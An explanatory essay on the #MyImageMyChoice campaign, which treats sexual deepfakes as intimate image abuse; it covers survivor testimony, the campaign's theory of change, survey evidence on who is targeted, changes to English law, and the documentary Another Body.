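# MyImageMyChoice: sexual deepfakes as intimate image abuse, and the campaign's theory of change

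## The campaign and how it expects to bring about change

#MyImageMyChoice is a coalition of survivors and advocates that campaigns against intimate image abuse, which means taking, making or sharing intimate images of a person without consent, or threatening to share them. It started in Britain in 2020. From the outset its members have treated sexual deepfakes as part of the same problem as leaked private photographs. A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording that someone has made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do or say what they did not. In a sexual deepfake, that person appears naked or in a sex act that never took place. "Survivor" is the campaign's usual word for a target of this abuse, and its organisers expect change to come mainly from survivors who tell the public, lawmakers and technology companies what happened to them.

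### From skilled hobbyists to a single photograph

The name "deepfake" dates to 2017, when a Reddit user called u/deepfakes posted a pornographic video with one person's face on another's body and explained that others could do the same (Huxford, 2025, *Why is it still legal to make deepfake porn?*). Reddit closed the thread after eight weeks. By then it had 90,000 subscribers, according to Vogue Singapore's 2021 article *Deepfakes are ruining lives*, which also introduced the new campaign.

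For some years, most people could not use the technique, because a convincing result required many good pictures of the target and a working knowledge of machine learning (Williams, 2024, *AI Experts, Officials, and Survivors Talk Policy Solutions*). This helps explain why the early targets included famous women. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* puts the turning point in 2023, when general-purpose AI models removed the need for skill and extensive footage. Nudify tools (apps, websites or chatbot functions that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a sexual image) can work from one picture. A 2023 study by the firm Security Hero, cited by PoliticsHome, found that anyone could make a one-minute sexual video of a real person from one clear image of the face, for free and in under 25 minutes.

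By January 2026 the problem had reached mainstream chatbots. UltraViolet (2026), an American women's rights group, joined other organisations in asking Apple to remove one chatbot, and the social network it belongs to, from its app store. The groups wrote that people were using the chatbot to make nonconsensual sexual images on a mass scale, including images of children.

### How the campaign began

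In My Image My Choice's first petition, *#MyImageMyChoice! Change laws on sharing private images without consent*, two women tell their stories under their first names, Ellesha and Ruby. Both had suffered an older form of the abuse, in which real pictures of them went online, and both had gone to the police.

Ellesha's former partner had secretly filmed them together, and after they split up in 2018 he put the videos on his Pornhub account. A woman who dated him later found them when she searched for his name. In an LBC radio interview, *'It's my job to help other people'*, Ellesha recalled that the officers were friendly but had no idea how to deal with her case. Police servers blocked the site, so she had to record her own screen to show them the evidence. The police arrested him a month after her report but never took his phone or other devices. Prosecutors then decided that they could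 not show that she was unaware of the camera, that he had uploaded the videos himself, or that he had meant to cause distress. In the petition, she is more critical of the police and writes that they questioned her "story, morals and character".

Only the last of the three gaps that made the case fail came from the wording of the law. The other two were gaps in the evidence, which a search of the man's devices might have filled.

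Ruby, a teacher in the West Midlands, found a holiday photograph of herself, topless at 17, on a website that sorted women by home town. Ten years earlier, the picture had been on Facebook for a month, in an album only her friends could open. She describes what followed most fully in *Ruby* (2021), an interview that came to the women's rights organisation Equality Now through the campaign. The women on the site alerted one another, and by the end of one day the police had more than 30 reports; Ruby puts the total number of women at around 100. An officer told her the force had no jurisdiction over a foreign website and implied that she was partly to blame for posting the photograph. A month after a second officer took over, the police closed the case and passed it to regional units, with no reference number or contact details.

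The women complained to the chief constable. At the meeting that followed, they learned that little had happened because officers had filed each report under a different category and nobody had linked the cases, although most had come in on the same day about the same site. Reports of hacking went to the cybercrime unit. If a woman had once sent the picture to a boyfriend, officers logged her report but did not count it as a crime. In their own WhatsApp group, the women had spotted connections between victims and likely local suspects.

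The campaign's method was to put survivors in front. Ellesha and Ruby write in the petition that they set up the campaign, but film-makers ran it. *Unmasking deepfakes* (2024), a webinar notice from the digital rights alliance AUDRi, lists Sophie Compton and Reuben Hamlyn as the campaign's co-founders. Livingston, in *A 28 year-old revenge porn victim in the UK tells her story*, describes Ruby's group as turning to a campaign that Compton was already helping to run.

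Compton and Hamlyn were old friends. They told Martin (2023) in *SXSW 2023* that Hamlyn had come across sexual deepfakes while researching right-wing communities online, and the two decided to make a film about them. Compton then approached the producer Elizabeth Woodward after a London screening of *The Great Hack*, Woodward's documentary about the misuse of Facebook data, and told her that the real problem with deepfakes was pornography and violence against women rather than politics. Woodward joined them, and the campaign developed alongside their documentary, *Another Body* (2023).

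WILLA's *#MYIMAGEMYCHOICE Campaign*, a description on the website of Woodward's production company, lists early partners including Time's Up UK, a movement for safety at work that followed the Harvey Weinstein case; the peer-support group Victims of Image Crime; and Not Your Porn, which campaigns against the porn industry's trade in nonconsensual material. Ellesha later worked with Not Your Porn. Aislinn O'Connell, a law lecturer at Royal Holloway, brought expertise in getting private images removed. The security company Sensity, one of the few bodies that counted deepfakes, supplied figures the campaign needed. Its 2021 count, as reported by Vogue Singapore, was 85,000 deepfakes in circulation, 90 per cent of them nonconsensual pornography featuring women.

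From the beginning, the campaign's case included deepfakes and the experiences of women targeted by them. Helen, a British writer, had found fake videos of herself in scenes of extreme sexual violence and never learned who made them. Gibi, a YouTuber with more than three million subscribers, had seen strangers sell videos with her face, and a company had offered to remove the videos for £500 each.

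### The first petition

The petition took its legal programme from *Shattering Lives and Myths*, a report by the law professor Clare McGlynn and colleagues. It has five demands for the law of England and Wales:

1. Recognise image-based sexual abuse as a sexual offence. The term is the legal scholars' name for intimate image abuse, and they chose it to mark the acts as sexual offences.
2. Give every complainant automatic anonymity. This hangs on the first demand: as Compton told Livingston, victims of "revenge porn" had no anonymity because the law mostly did not class the offence as sexual.
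3. Cover all forms of the abuse, including threats to share images and fake media.
4. Remove the need to prove a motive. Under the law of the time, My Image My Choice argued, a perpetrator could escape by saying that he "did it for a laugh".
5. Extend civil legal aid, which is public money for legal help outside the criminal courts, to advice on these offences.

Ellesha and Ruby add that criminal law alone will not solve the problem, and they call for better policy on education, enforcement and the responsibilities of platforms, with funding for victim services. Their own cases support this, since the fourth demand would have removed only one of the three obstacles in Ellesha's case, and none of the five demands would have made Ruby's police force connect thirty reports about one website.

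On 15 May 2026 the petition had 45,683 signatures. It had already passed 45,000 in the spring of 2021, so almost everyone who signed did so in its first months. Signatures could do the most good then, because the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, was consulting the public on intimate images. The campaign urged supporters to respond and sent in survivors' testimonies, some of which appeared in the consultation paper, as Vogue Singapore reported. It also won the support of several members of Parliament, including Jess Phillips and Maria Miller.

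### The United States and the summit of March 2024

The organisers planned early on to turn to American legislation in 2021. Woodward told Martin that by the spring of 2023 they had testified to the Law Commission, the World Economic Forum and a White House task force, and had started a second petition, against the website MrDeepfakes.

The campaign organised its largest event, an online summit on 19 and 20 March 2024, with the dating app Bumble and the Reclaim Coalition. VAWnet, an American library of resources on domestic and sexual violence, announced it in *Virtual Summit on Deepfake Abuse* as the first global summit on the subject. Panorama Global's *The Reclaim Coalition* describes the coalition as a network that brings together civil society groups, academics and law enforcement agencies against nonconsensual intimate imagery. Survivors, lawyers, investors, AI researchers and officials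 spoke at the summit.

They wanted different things. Hany Farid, a professor at Berkeley, and the disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz wanted Google and other large companies to keep sites and apps for abusive deepfakes out of search results. Farid thought Google only needed to enforce its existing rules. He also wanted Congress to reform Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the American law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, because he believed this immunity left companies with no financial reason to act. The lawyer Carrie Goldberg pointed to a more basic gap in the law. Only about a dozen states had laws against making or distributing sexually explicit deepfakes, though others were slowly amending their statutes. Ann Olivarius, an anti-discrimination lawyer, went furthest and called for restrictions on the First Amendment, the constitutional protection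 of free speech. Williams calls such limits "a notoriously hard sell" in the United States. Technology companies were now a central focus, whereas in the British petition they had shared one line with education and policing.

Nearly every speaker agreed that watermarks would not do much for victims. These are signals in AI-generated images that identify them as artificial, and President Biden's executive order on AI had recommended them. Fatima Anwar, of the human rights organisation WITNESS, explained that most abusive deepfakes are already openly labelled or sit on websites for AI-generated material. Their makers are not trying to fool anyone. "Everyone could know that it's a fake video, and it's still a violation," she said.

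Her argument applies to most cases, but not all. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, reported on an Egyptian teenager who took her own life after a blackmailer threatened her with fabricated images. She left a note begging her mother to believe that she was not the girl in them. Proof that the pictures were fake would have mattered in that case, although a blackmailer has good reason to choose a tool that doesn't mark its images as fake.

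There is little record of the campaign after that summer. Its last dated appearance is a Panorama Global panel on 12 June 2024 that included Compton, as co-founder, and Woodward. Press coverage and partners' pages from 2025 and 2026 show no new action by #MyImageMyChoice. The coalition may not have dissolved, however, and people were still signing its second petition, *#BlockMrDeepfakes and the 9500+ websites dedicated to image-based sexual abuse*, in May 2026, a year after the petition's main target had closed. By then other people were leading the effort in Britain. McGlynn (2026), in *Image-Based Abuse Petition Delivered to 10 Downing Street*, describes a gathering on 6 February 2026 to mark a new offence of creating or requesting sexually explicit deepfakes without consent, which met part of the third demand. She credits Baroness Charlotte Owen with leading the effort, and went to Downing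 Street with the campaign group #JodieCampaigns, among others.

### The chain of steps

A theory of change sets out the steps by which a campaign expects its actions to produce the result it wants. The organisers of #MyImageMyChoice do not appear to have published one, but it can be reconstructed from their statements between 2021 and 2024. The organisers rename the harm so that people see it as abuse rather than a kind of pornography, and they expect this to make it easier for survivors to speak. Survivors' accounts would then reach the public and lawmakers. Lawmakers would change the law, and technology companies would change their conduct under pressure from both groups, which would reduce abuse.

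The first two steps depend on each other. Compton told Martin that people play the harm down by asking whether it matters if the body isn't yours, and that this keeps women silent. A name that treats the harm as serious is meant to help women speak, and each woman who speaks makes it easier for the next. Compton gave the example of Gibi, the first YouTuber to talk publicly about being a target, and credited her with making it easier for women streamers on Twitch to speak out in 2023. That influence is hard to verify. According to Euronews (2023), the Twitch scandal centred on a male streamer who had paid to watch sexual deepfakes and apologised in tears, and many of the women named in it had not known that the material existed. Gibi's example may have helped them respond, but the scandal forced them to confront the subject.

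Much the same happened when the campaign tried to reach lawmakers. In January 2024 sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, and her fans rallied to have them removed. "Every [US] senator started taking our calls after that Taylor Swift story," Compton told Kent (2024), in *We Need A Digital #MeToo*. By her account, then, a celebrity's case gave the campaign the access to senators that years of testimony had not. The campaign could prepare for such a moment by having survivors willing to talk and proposals ready. The Law Commission's review is better evidence for the step from testimony to lawmakers, because there the testimony went directly to the people drafting proposals, without a scandal to prompt it.

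Compton was most explicit about how law would influence companies. She told Context that firms were harder to persuade while no legislation was in place, and that a ban would make clear to both society and the technology companies where they stood. However, social media platforms banned deepfakes in 2018 after public pressure alone, which is some evidence that companies can act without legislation. The bans did not solve the problem for long, because deepfake makers moved to dedicated sites and, according to Vogue Singapore, lawmakers' inaction emboldened them.

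The organisers said least about the last step, how new rules would reduce abuse, and the British record gives reason to doubt that they would. Sharing private sexual images to cause distress became a crime in 2015. Over the next four years, Livingston reports, complaints more than doubled while the percentage that led to charges fell by 23 per cent. More complaints may only mean that more victims came forward, but the lower charging rate suggests that the police were not keeping up. Emma Pickering of the domestic abuse charity Refuge told Kent that police forces blame a lack of resources and the difficulty of proving who was responsible, but that with the right skills they could often prove it. In late 2025, Indicator found that the images were as easy to generate as ever, despite some progress against their distribution.

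Hamlyn expected things to get worse unless someone changed both the culture among young men and their easy access to such sites. Ruby came to a similar view. After her complaint, her local police force invited her to help with its lessons in schools and colleges. She wanted the lessons to focus less on how to stay safe online and more on the consequences for people who exploit another person's trust.

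## Why the campaign calls sexual deepfakes intimate image abuse

The campaign classes sexual deepfakes as image-based sexual abuse, which law professors Clare McGlynn and Erika Rackley defined as the "non-consensual creation and/or distribution of private sexual images". *The Weaponisation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) adopts this wording in its critique of British deepfake law. The campaign also counts threats to share such images. McGlynn and Rackley's definition covers private sexual images created or shared without the consent of the person in them, regardless of why someone made the image or whether it damaged anyone's reputation. Because a deepfake shows a scene that never took place, "private" has to mean the kind of scene that people normally keep private.

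Older legal categories protect other interests. Defamation law protects a person's reputation against false statements, so it offers little help against a video that everybody knows is fake. Breach of privacy usually concerns true information that someone wanted to keep to herself. Copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it, who may be the abuser. Disinformation mainly wrongs the audience by misleading them.

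The category under which an image is reported can decide whether a platform removes it. Researchers at the University of Michigan and Florida International University made five nude deepfakes of people who did not exist and posted them on X from ten accounts. They reported half as copyright infringements and half as nonconsensual nudity. Within a day, X took down the images reported for copyright, but three weeks later it had removed none of the others, according to Indicator's *Synthetic non consensual intimate imagery*, a digest of research on the subject.

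The campaign's preferred term, "deepfake abuse", also avoids the word "pornography". McGlynn and Toparlak (2024), in *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, explain the objection: pornography generally means lawful material whose performers consented, so the word plays down the harm and makes it harder for survivors to describe what happened to them. Some critics of the industry would reply that all pornography is abusive. *The Weaponisation of Artificial Intelligence* warns that the word also encourages legislators to draft offences that require proof that an image is pornographic, or that its maker wanted sexual gratification.

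### Comparing fake images with real ones

Set out in steps, the case for including fakes is short:

1. Intimate image abuse is wrong because someone puts another person's image to sexual use without consent.
2. Anyone who makes or shares a sexual deepfake of a real person without consent does the same.
3. Sexual deepfakes therefore belong in one category with leaked and secretly taken photographs.

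McGlynn and Toparlak support this by comparing deepfakes to voyeurism, which most legal systems punish even if the voyeur never shows the recording to anyone. They call making deepfakes "the new voyeurism". The maker decides how the woman looks, talks and acts, and the deepfake can spoil even the innocent photograph it was made from. One woman said that a picture she had once treasured now felt like "the picture of an assault".

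One objection is that a fake reveals nothing true about the victim, since a voyeur sees the victim's real body and a nudify tool makes one up. Many people give this difference some weight. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports a mid-2023 survey in which 16,693 adults in ten countries rated whether various acts should be crimes, from −2 (definitely not) to 2 (definitely). Sharing a real image scored 0.27 points higher than sharing a deepfake of an ordinary person, and secretly filming or photographing someone scored 0.56 points higher than making a deepfake.

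The objection is right that only a real image exposes the victim's body, but exposure can't be the whole wrong. If a stranger secretly films a woman whose nude pictures are already public, he learns nothing new about her body and still wrongs her. A fake can also deny a woman the choice of whether to make the picture, which she may have had with a leaked one. In a survey of British teenagers by the nonprofit Internet Matters, which Indicator summarises, 55 per cent thought a deepfake nude would be worse than a real one. A 16-year-old girl explained that she would at least have chosen to make the real picture.

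The argument puts fakes and real images in one category, but it doesn't imply they are equally serious. McGlynn and Toparlak go further and call deepfakes "even more nefarious" than ordinary image-taking, because they are easier to make and the maker need not be near the victim. Those are good reasons to expect more deepfakes, but they don't make each one worse.

### Hard cases

Under the definition, labelling a video as fake changes nothing, as Fatima Anwar said at the 2024 summit. The public seems to agree. In a 2021 study that Umbach and colleagues cite, respondents judged that making and posting labelled sexual deepfakes was highly harmful and deserved punishment.

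Explaining what is wrong with a deepfake is harder when its maker never shares it. The philosopher Carl Öhman calls this the "pervert's dilemma". Most people see nothing wrong with a private sexual fantasy about a real person, and an unshared deepfake seems much like one. According to Umbach and colleagues' summary, Öhman answers that the comparison works only if one looks at the act in isolation, and that making such videos is wrong in the context of gender inequality and violence against women.

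This explains what is wrong with the practice as a whole better than it explains what one maker does to one woman. It also fits awkwardly with a definition built on consent, because men in deepfakes haven't consented either. McGlynn and Toparlak instead argue that the file can leak through malice, accident or hacking, and they ask why a man's fantasy should outweigh a woman's autonomy, privacy and dignity. The risk of a leak is real, but it is small if the maker deletes the file at once. Unlike someone who only fantasises, though, even that maker has taken a woman's photograph and turned it into a realistic sexual record of her. That is enough to make private creation wrong, though probably less wrong than sharing.

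Survey respondents make a similar distinction. *‘It’s still abuse’* (Henry, Beard and Given, 2026) gave short scenarios to 7,231 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. Respondents strongly condemned AI-generated abuse, but they found images made only for personal use less unacceptable than images meant for distribution. Some people are also relaxed about real images of themselves that were never shared. In *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025), a Dutch woman said she saw no problem in a man keeping footage of her, since it "never came out".

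Two more cases depend on what counts as "sexual". Early in 2026, users of the chatbot Grok had it edit pictures of women to show them in bikinis. The End Violence Against Women Coalition (2026), a British campaign group, notes that English law may not cover a plain bikini picture, although it does cover underwear and probably transparent clothing. The coalition wants a definition that depends on context, so that the law would also protect a Muslim woman if someone edits her headscarf out of a photograph, which can both violate her and put her in danger.

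If the wrong is sexual use, the bikini picture counts as intimate image abuse when its maker wanted to sexualise the woman, however much of her body it covers. The headscarf picture may have no sexual purpose, so it would count only if the woman depicted decides what is intimate. A court would then need a way to establish that the maker knew, or should have known, what the headscarf meant to her.

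The definition is hardest to apply to the performer whose body appears under someone else's face. Her own face is gone, so people may not recognise her, and if she agreed to a commercial film, the footage was never private. But she did not agree to its use in a deepfake. Some women never validly consented to the original footage either. McGlynn and Toparlak report that deepfake makers have used videos from the GirlsDoPorn sex-trafficking case. An argument based only on a person's likeness leaves these women out, even though deepfake makers used their bodies sexually without permission.

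### Women, men and the two ways of counting

The campaign also claims that sexual deepfakes are a form of violence against women. The lack of consent alone can't establish this, since consent matters equally for everyone.

Counts of online material support the claim. Security Hero's 2023 report, which McGlynn and Toparlak cite, found that 99 per cent of the sexual deepfake videos it counted featured women. But counting videos gives more weight to celebrities, because they appear in more of them. Researchers who examined MrDeepfakes in November 2023 found 43,000 videos and identified 3,803 people in them. Indicator reports that the ten most targeted celebrities each appeared in 400 to 900 videos, while more than 40 per cent of the people appeared in only one.

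Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, avoided this problem by counting people. In July 2026 he searched 160 websites for the names of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the European Union, and found 138 women and nine men on them. After he adjusted for age, seniority, politics and other factors, the odds of appearing on these sites were 33 times higher for women. Some of these politicians did not appear in a deepfake; a site had placed their biography and ordinary photographs beside a link to a nudify tool. The choice of websites may exaggerate the gap, because some specialise in covert pictures of women in public life, but it is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

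In surveys of the general public, by contrast, men report more of this abuse than women. In November 2026 Nicola Henry's team at RMIT University in Melbourne published results from more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. According to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026), 7 per cent said they had experienced at least one form of AI-generated image abuse, including threats, since turning 18. The rate was 10.2 per cent for men and 3.8 per cent for women. The ten-country survey of 2023 had found the same pattern.

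| Source | What it counts | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Hero, cited by McGlynn and Toparlak | Sexual deepfake videos online, 2023 | 99% of videos | 1% of videos |
| Shultz | EU parliamentarians found on deepfake and related sites, 2026 | about 1 in 14 | about 1 in 500 |
| Umbach and colleagues (2024) | Adults who say someone made a sexual deepfake video of them | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Umbach and colleagues (2025) | Adults who say someone digitally altered an image to show them as nude or sexual | 6.6% | 9.4% |
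| RMIT survey, reported by Xinhua | Adults who report any AI-generated image abuse, including threats | 3.8% | 10.2% |

Both kinds of figure can be right because they measure different things. Websites show what people publish for an audience, and that audience mostly wants images of women. Surveys also include threats and images shared between acquaintances. Criminals who extort money with sexual images have increasingly targeted men, which may partly explain men's higher rate.

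People can also report only what they know about. Umbach and colleagues suggest that women may be less likely to find out, for instance when men share the images among themselves. Henry told The Queenslander, in *AI technology concerns grow with new study into image abuse* (2026), that some people will never learn that the images exist. In the 2023 survey, men were nearly twice as likely as women to say they were quite familiar with sexual deepfakes, so they may also have been quicker to recognise one. None of this shows that women's true rate is higher than men's. When only one or two per cent of people report something, a few careless or joking answers can also noticeably change the result.

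In the 2023 survey, reported rates of image abuse differed more by sexuality than by sex. Across all forms of image abuse, real and fake, 38.5 per cent of LGBTQ+ respondents reported at least one experience, compared with 20.5 per cent of others. The overall rates for men and women were almost identical, at 22.7 and 22.3 per cent, though in South Korea 24 per cent of women reported abuse, compared with 13.6 per cent of men.

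Women reported worse consequences. They were 1.69 times as likely as men to say that the abuse had harmed their mental health and twice as likely to suffer other abuse by the same person, while men more often found the experience funny or flattering. In the 2026 survey, too, women reported more fear for their safety. In the 2023 survey, 57 per cent of perpetrators were men and 31 per cent were women, and most of the rest were unknown. The evidence therefore supports the claim of gendered violence, since published videos mostly show women, most perpetrators are men and women report worse harm. It does not support the claim that nearly everyone targeted is a woman, so campaigners go beyond their evidence when they move from "99 per cent of videos" to "99 per cent of victims".

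### What the public thinks

If the campaign's renaming works, people should come to see sexual deepfakes as abuse, though most already do when researchers ask in general terms. Umbach and colleagues asked respondents in ten countries how far they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that people "shouldn't get upset" about a deepfake made without their permission. The median answer in every country was 1, strong disagreement. In an American study of 315 people, which Indicator summarises, large majorities called making and sharing such images "totally unacceptable", but respondents were more tolerant of people who looked for them.

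The firm Crest Advisory surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,700 people for the British police. One in four saw nothing wrong with making and sharing sexual deepfakes without consent, or felt neutral about it, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council announcement *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025). In one scenario, someone makes an intimate deepfake of a partner, tells the partner about it, and shares it with others after an argument. Thirteen per cent said this should be both legally and morally acceptable, and another 9 per cent were neutral. Most respondents thought being the target of a sexual deepfake was less harmful than other listed offences, such as phone theft or scams.

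The headline figure of one in four combines approval with indifference, so it overstates support. The ranking below phone theft is a bigger problem for the campaign. The police chiefs suggest that people underrate the harm partly because they do not see the images as "real", a distinction the campaign wants them to give up.

### From the campaign's definition to English law

Before 2023, English law was poorly suited to deepfakes because the 2015 offence required an intention to cause distress and covered only images that came at least partly from a camera. The Online Safety Act 2023 replaced it with new offences in the Sexual Offences Act 2003. It is now a crime in England and Wales to intentionally share an intimate image without the person's consent, unless the sharer reasonably believed the person had consented. Prosecutors don't have to prove a motive, but an intention to humiliate or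 to obtain sexual gratification makes the offence more serious, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. Threatening to share an intimate image is also a crime. The law covers computer-made images that look like photographs or films, but not drawings.

Making a sexual deepfake without sharing it stayed legal until 6 February 2026. *The Weaponisation of Artificial Intelligence* records that the Law Commission had advised against criminalising the "making" of an intimate image without consent. Parliament went against that advice in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made it an offence to create or request sexually explicit deepfakes.

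The government is now considering whether to go further, and on 2 December 2026 it opened an eight-week call for evidence on images that people use to degrade, sexualise or threaten women and girls. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026), the images may be real, altered or synthetic, and they need not be intimate; one example is an ordinary photograph that someone reposts with sexual comments. The focus has shifted from what an image shows to what people do with it. The ministry's definition mentions only women and girls, even though men reported more AI-generated abuse in the RMIT survey a month earlier.

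These laws match much of what #MyImageMyChoice asked for in its first petition. They treat the abuse as a sexual offence, cover fakes and threats, and no longer require proof of motive. It is much harder to show that the campaign caused them. Its clearest contribution is the testimony it gave the Law Commission, but the Commission then opposed making it an offence to create sexual deepfakes. The petition also took its demands from McGlynn and her colleagues, who advised lawmakers too, so the match may only reflect their influence on both.

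The End Violence Against Women Coalition credits the creation offence to its own work and that of the survivor Jodie, #NotYourPorn, McGlynn and the magazine Glamour UK, but does not name #MyImageMyChoice. Elena Michael of #NotYourPorn, an early partner of the campaign, said that Jodie's experience had shaped the law. This supports the campaign's general belief in testimony, but does not show that the campaign's own testimony was decisive. Jodie complained that it had taken the Grok scandal to bring the offence into force.

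### Whether criminal law prevents the abuse

Umbach and colleagues doubt that such laws deter many people. Australia and South Korea had strong laws in 2023, yet their residents reported a good deal of image abuse. Shultz likewise found that politicians in countries with specific deepfake laws were no less exposed, which he attributes to weak enforcement. Neither comparison is conclusive, because countries may pass laws in response to a serious problem. The 2023 survey also asked about any abuse since the age of 18, including abuse from before the laws existed. And national laws may do little against people abroad who upload videos of politicians.

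Only 4 per cent of the people who reported abuse to Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline also went to the police, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC). When someone does report a deepfake, the police may have less evidence than in a case about real images. *Traces of Abuse* (Wyss, Turk and colleagues, 2026) compares the two situations. A secretly filmed video may show the abuser's flat or tattoos, and often only one person could have made it, whereas anyone who can see a woman's public photographs could have made a deepfake of her. Police who search a suspect's devices may find the tool, the source photographs and the finished images, but they need a reason to suspect him first. The paper uses invented scenarios rather than police files, so it shows how an investigation can fail but not how often this happens.

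Many survivors also want the images taken down, which a conviction does not achieve. This was the most common reason people in the 2023 survey gave for reporting their abuse (36 per cent), slightly ahead of punishing the perpetrator (33 per cent). The End Violence Against Women Coalition asks for takedown orders within 48 hours and for remedies in the civil courts. Henry and colleagues favour education and restorative justice, in which offenders face the harm they have done and try to repair it.

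McGlynn and Toparlak defend criminal law on other grounds, arguing that a law makes clear to victims, perpetrators and everyone else that the conduct is wrong, and that attitudes and behaviour can then change. The police survey offers little sign of a quick effect, since a quarter of respondents were untroubled two years after Parliament made sharing sexual deepfakes a crime. But there is no earlier survey to show whether that share had been falling, and the offence of creating them was not yet in force.

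Like Compton, they expect a criminal law to change how companies behave. If making these images is a crime, the websites and apps that exist to produce them can no longer claim a lawful purpose, and payment firms and search engines lose an excuse for dealing with those sites and apps. On this view, the offence could reduce abuse even if the police rarely caught individual makers, as long as someone made the companies act.

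## Survivor testimony and the documentary Another Body

#MyImageMyChoice gives survivors the task of persuading lawmakers to create offences and companies to drop websites. Its organisers have three reasons for this, which they tend to mix together in interviews but which need different kinds of evidence.

The campaigners argue that survivors know where the police and platforms fail. In GirlTalkHQ's *A Dive Into The Danger Of Deepfakes, In New Documentary 'Another Body'*, Compton describes survivors as people who "have been on the frontlines". Supporting the claim about police and platforms would require accounts from many survivors, including some with no link to a campaign, and checking them against police and company records.

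The organisers also think personal stories persuade people. Compton wanted the film to "bring home the human cost", and Hamlyn told Eye For Film he hoped it would reach legislators and inspire them to act. An experiment could test whether such stories persuade by comparing people who have heard a survivor's account with people who have not.

Finally, they believe that speaking out relieves shame. Compton told Kent that anyone who speaks out, even to a mother or a friend, "starts to take the power out of" the abuse. To test this, researchers would have to follow survivors over time, including those who stay silent, because those who speak out may have had more support to begin with.

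### The search for "Mike"

In *Another Body*, an interview for the magazine Dazed, Compton told Smith (2023) that the directors spent about three months on the anonymous message board 4chan. On a specialist's advice, they ran single frames from sexual deepfakes through an image search. One frame led to a 22-year-old engineering student in Connecticut, whom the documentary calls Taylor, and to a Pornhub profile that seemed to impersonate her.

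The directors worried that they might be the first to tell Taylor about the deepfakes. After consulting survivors and a lawyer, they sent her details of legal and psychological help and mentioned that they were making a film. Taylor already knew about the videos because an acquaintance had sent her a link a week or two earlier, and strangers who believed they were real were contacting her. She agreed to take part after about one call. Many of the other women the directors approached never replied. In her interview with Mullen, in *Another Body Shows the Darker Side of Deepfakes and AI*, Compton praised Taylor as "one in a million", which is also a reason not to treat Taylor's story as typical.

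The directors had also found deepfakes of "Julia", a student at the same university. They suspected a connection but interviewed the two women separately and did not put them in touch. They may have been right to protect each woman's confidence, but for a time they had a clue that neither woman had. Taylor and Julia, the only two women among 50 students on their engineering programme, then discovered each other's stories on their own. They concluded that the videos were probably made by a former friend, "Mike", who wanted revenge because they would no longer act as his stand-in therapists. The trail also led to videos of Gibi, the YouTuber who had joined the campaign early on. Compton said they could identify Mike only because he had made so many deepfakes and left so many traces.

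The police were little help to Taylor and asked what she had done to make someone do this. Rodgers reports in *The rise of AI 'porn'* that creating such videos was legal in Connecticut, and that Mike neither confirmed nor denied making them when officers eventually called him. They took no further action. When the film was released, Gibi was pursuing her own legal case against Mike, and the accusation still rested on the women's investigation.

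Two omissions affect the film's value as evidence about policing. The directors obtained the police report, which Hamlyn found "apathetic and lazy", but left it out because they wanted survivors to lead the story. They also cut a scene in which Taylor gets a detective. Hamlyn told Mullen that this happened only because Taylor's father had a friend whose cousin worked for the state police. Viewers hear one side and do not learn that a detective took the case. The scene might have helped the campaign, since it suggests that a victim without such a connection would have got less from the police.

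### Hiding Taylor behind another face

Compton and Hamlyn planned from the start to disguise Taylor with a deepfake. Hamlyn said few survivors had spoken publicly by then because those who did had received a lot of abuse. Taylor liked the idea of reclaiming the technology.

Taylor recorded video diaries, and the team used AI to replace her face with that of an actor, whom Hamlyn calls the "face veil". The new face kept Taylor's expressions. Rodgers reports that the audience watches her for about ten minutes before learning of the disguise.

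The directors see no contradiction in using a deepfake in a film against deepfake abuse. Taylor and the actor both consented, and Compton told GirlTalkHQ that the problem is people using the technology "to violate consent". Their position follows from the campaign's consent-based definition of the abuse.

Lisa Kennedy, who reviewed the film for the New York Times, acknowledged the directors' compassion and transparency but thought the disguise raised ethical questions that the film "doesn't quite resolve". One such question is about the viewers, who believe for ten minutes that they are looking at Taylor and have not consented to the deception. Hamlyn accepts that film-makers must tell their audience about the disguise. He also told Mullen that it shows people who have seen only clumsy celebrity face swaps how powerful the technology is. That seems a fair defence of a short deception, given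 that the film corrects it and is about how easily such videos fool people.

Other documentary makers have been more cautious. In *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020), David France used similar technology to protect gay and lesbian people fleeing persecution. He told viewers about it at the start, and his team left a blurred halo around each altered face as a constant reminder. This approach is more candid, but it would have ruined the demonstration Compton and Hamlyn wanted.

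The actor's position can be unclear too. When Benjamin Field used a deepfake in his 2022 documentary about the television producer Gerry Anderson, the first three performers he approached refused because nobody could tell them whether they would be acting or serving as a body double. Compton has called for contracts that specify how a film-maker may use someone's data and for how long. Such a contract would give the person lending their face some of the control that the directors gave Taylor.

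### Who the film reached

*Another Body* opened at the South by Southwest festival in March 2023, where it won a special jury award for innovation in storytelling. Rotten Tomatoes counted 33 reviews, 91 per cent of them positive. Its recorded box office was only $24,384, probably a few thousand tickets. More people will have seen it on streaming services and on the BBC, but Compton told GirlTalkHQ that the directors had to build its distribution "piece by piece" because streaming companies had stopped backing independent documentaries.

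The organisers also used the film to get meetings with people in power. Taylor and Gibi went to the White House, and Compton told GirlTalkHQ that their testimony was "pivotal" in getting deepfake pornography into President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. But at about the same time, she told Mullen that she had expected the order to contain a lot about deepfakes, and that it did not seem to have changed much for survivors.

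### Do survivors' stories persuade people?

No published experiment appears to have tested the campaign's claim directly by comparing the attitudes of people who had seen a real survivor's account of deepfake abuse with those of people who had not. The closest is *Deepfake/Real Harms*, a set of three experiments with 1,628 participants. Researchers at University College Cork designed a ten-minute online exercise to increase empathy with victims and correct myths, such as the belief that a deepfake is harmless because it is not real. The exercise reduced participants' belief in the myths and partly reduced their intentions to watch, share or make sexual deepfakes. The effect on watching was still present between one week and one month later.

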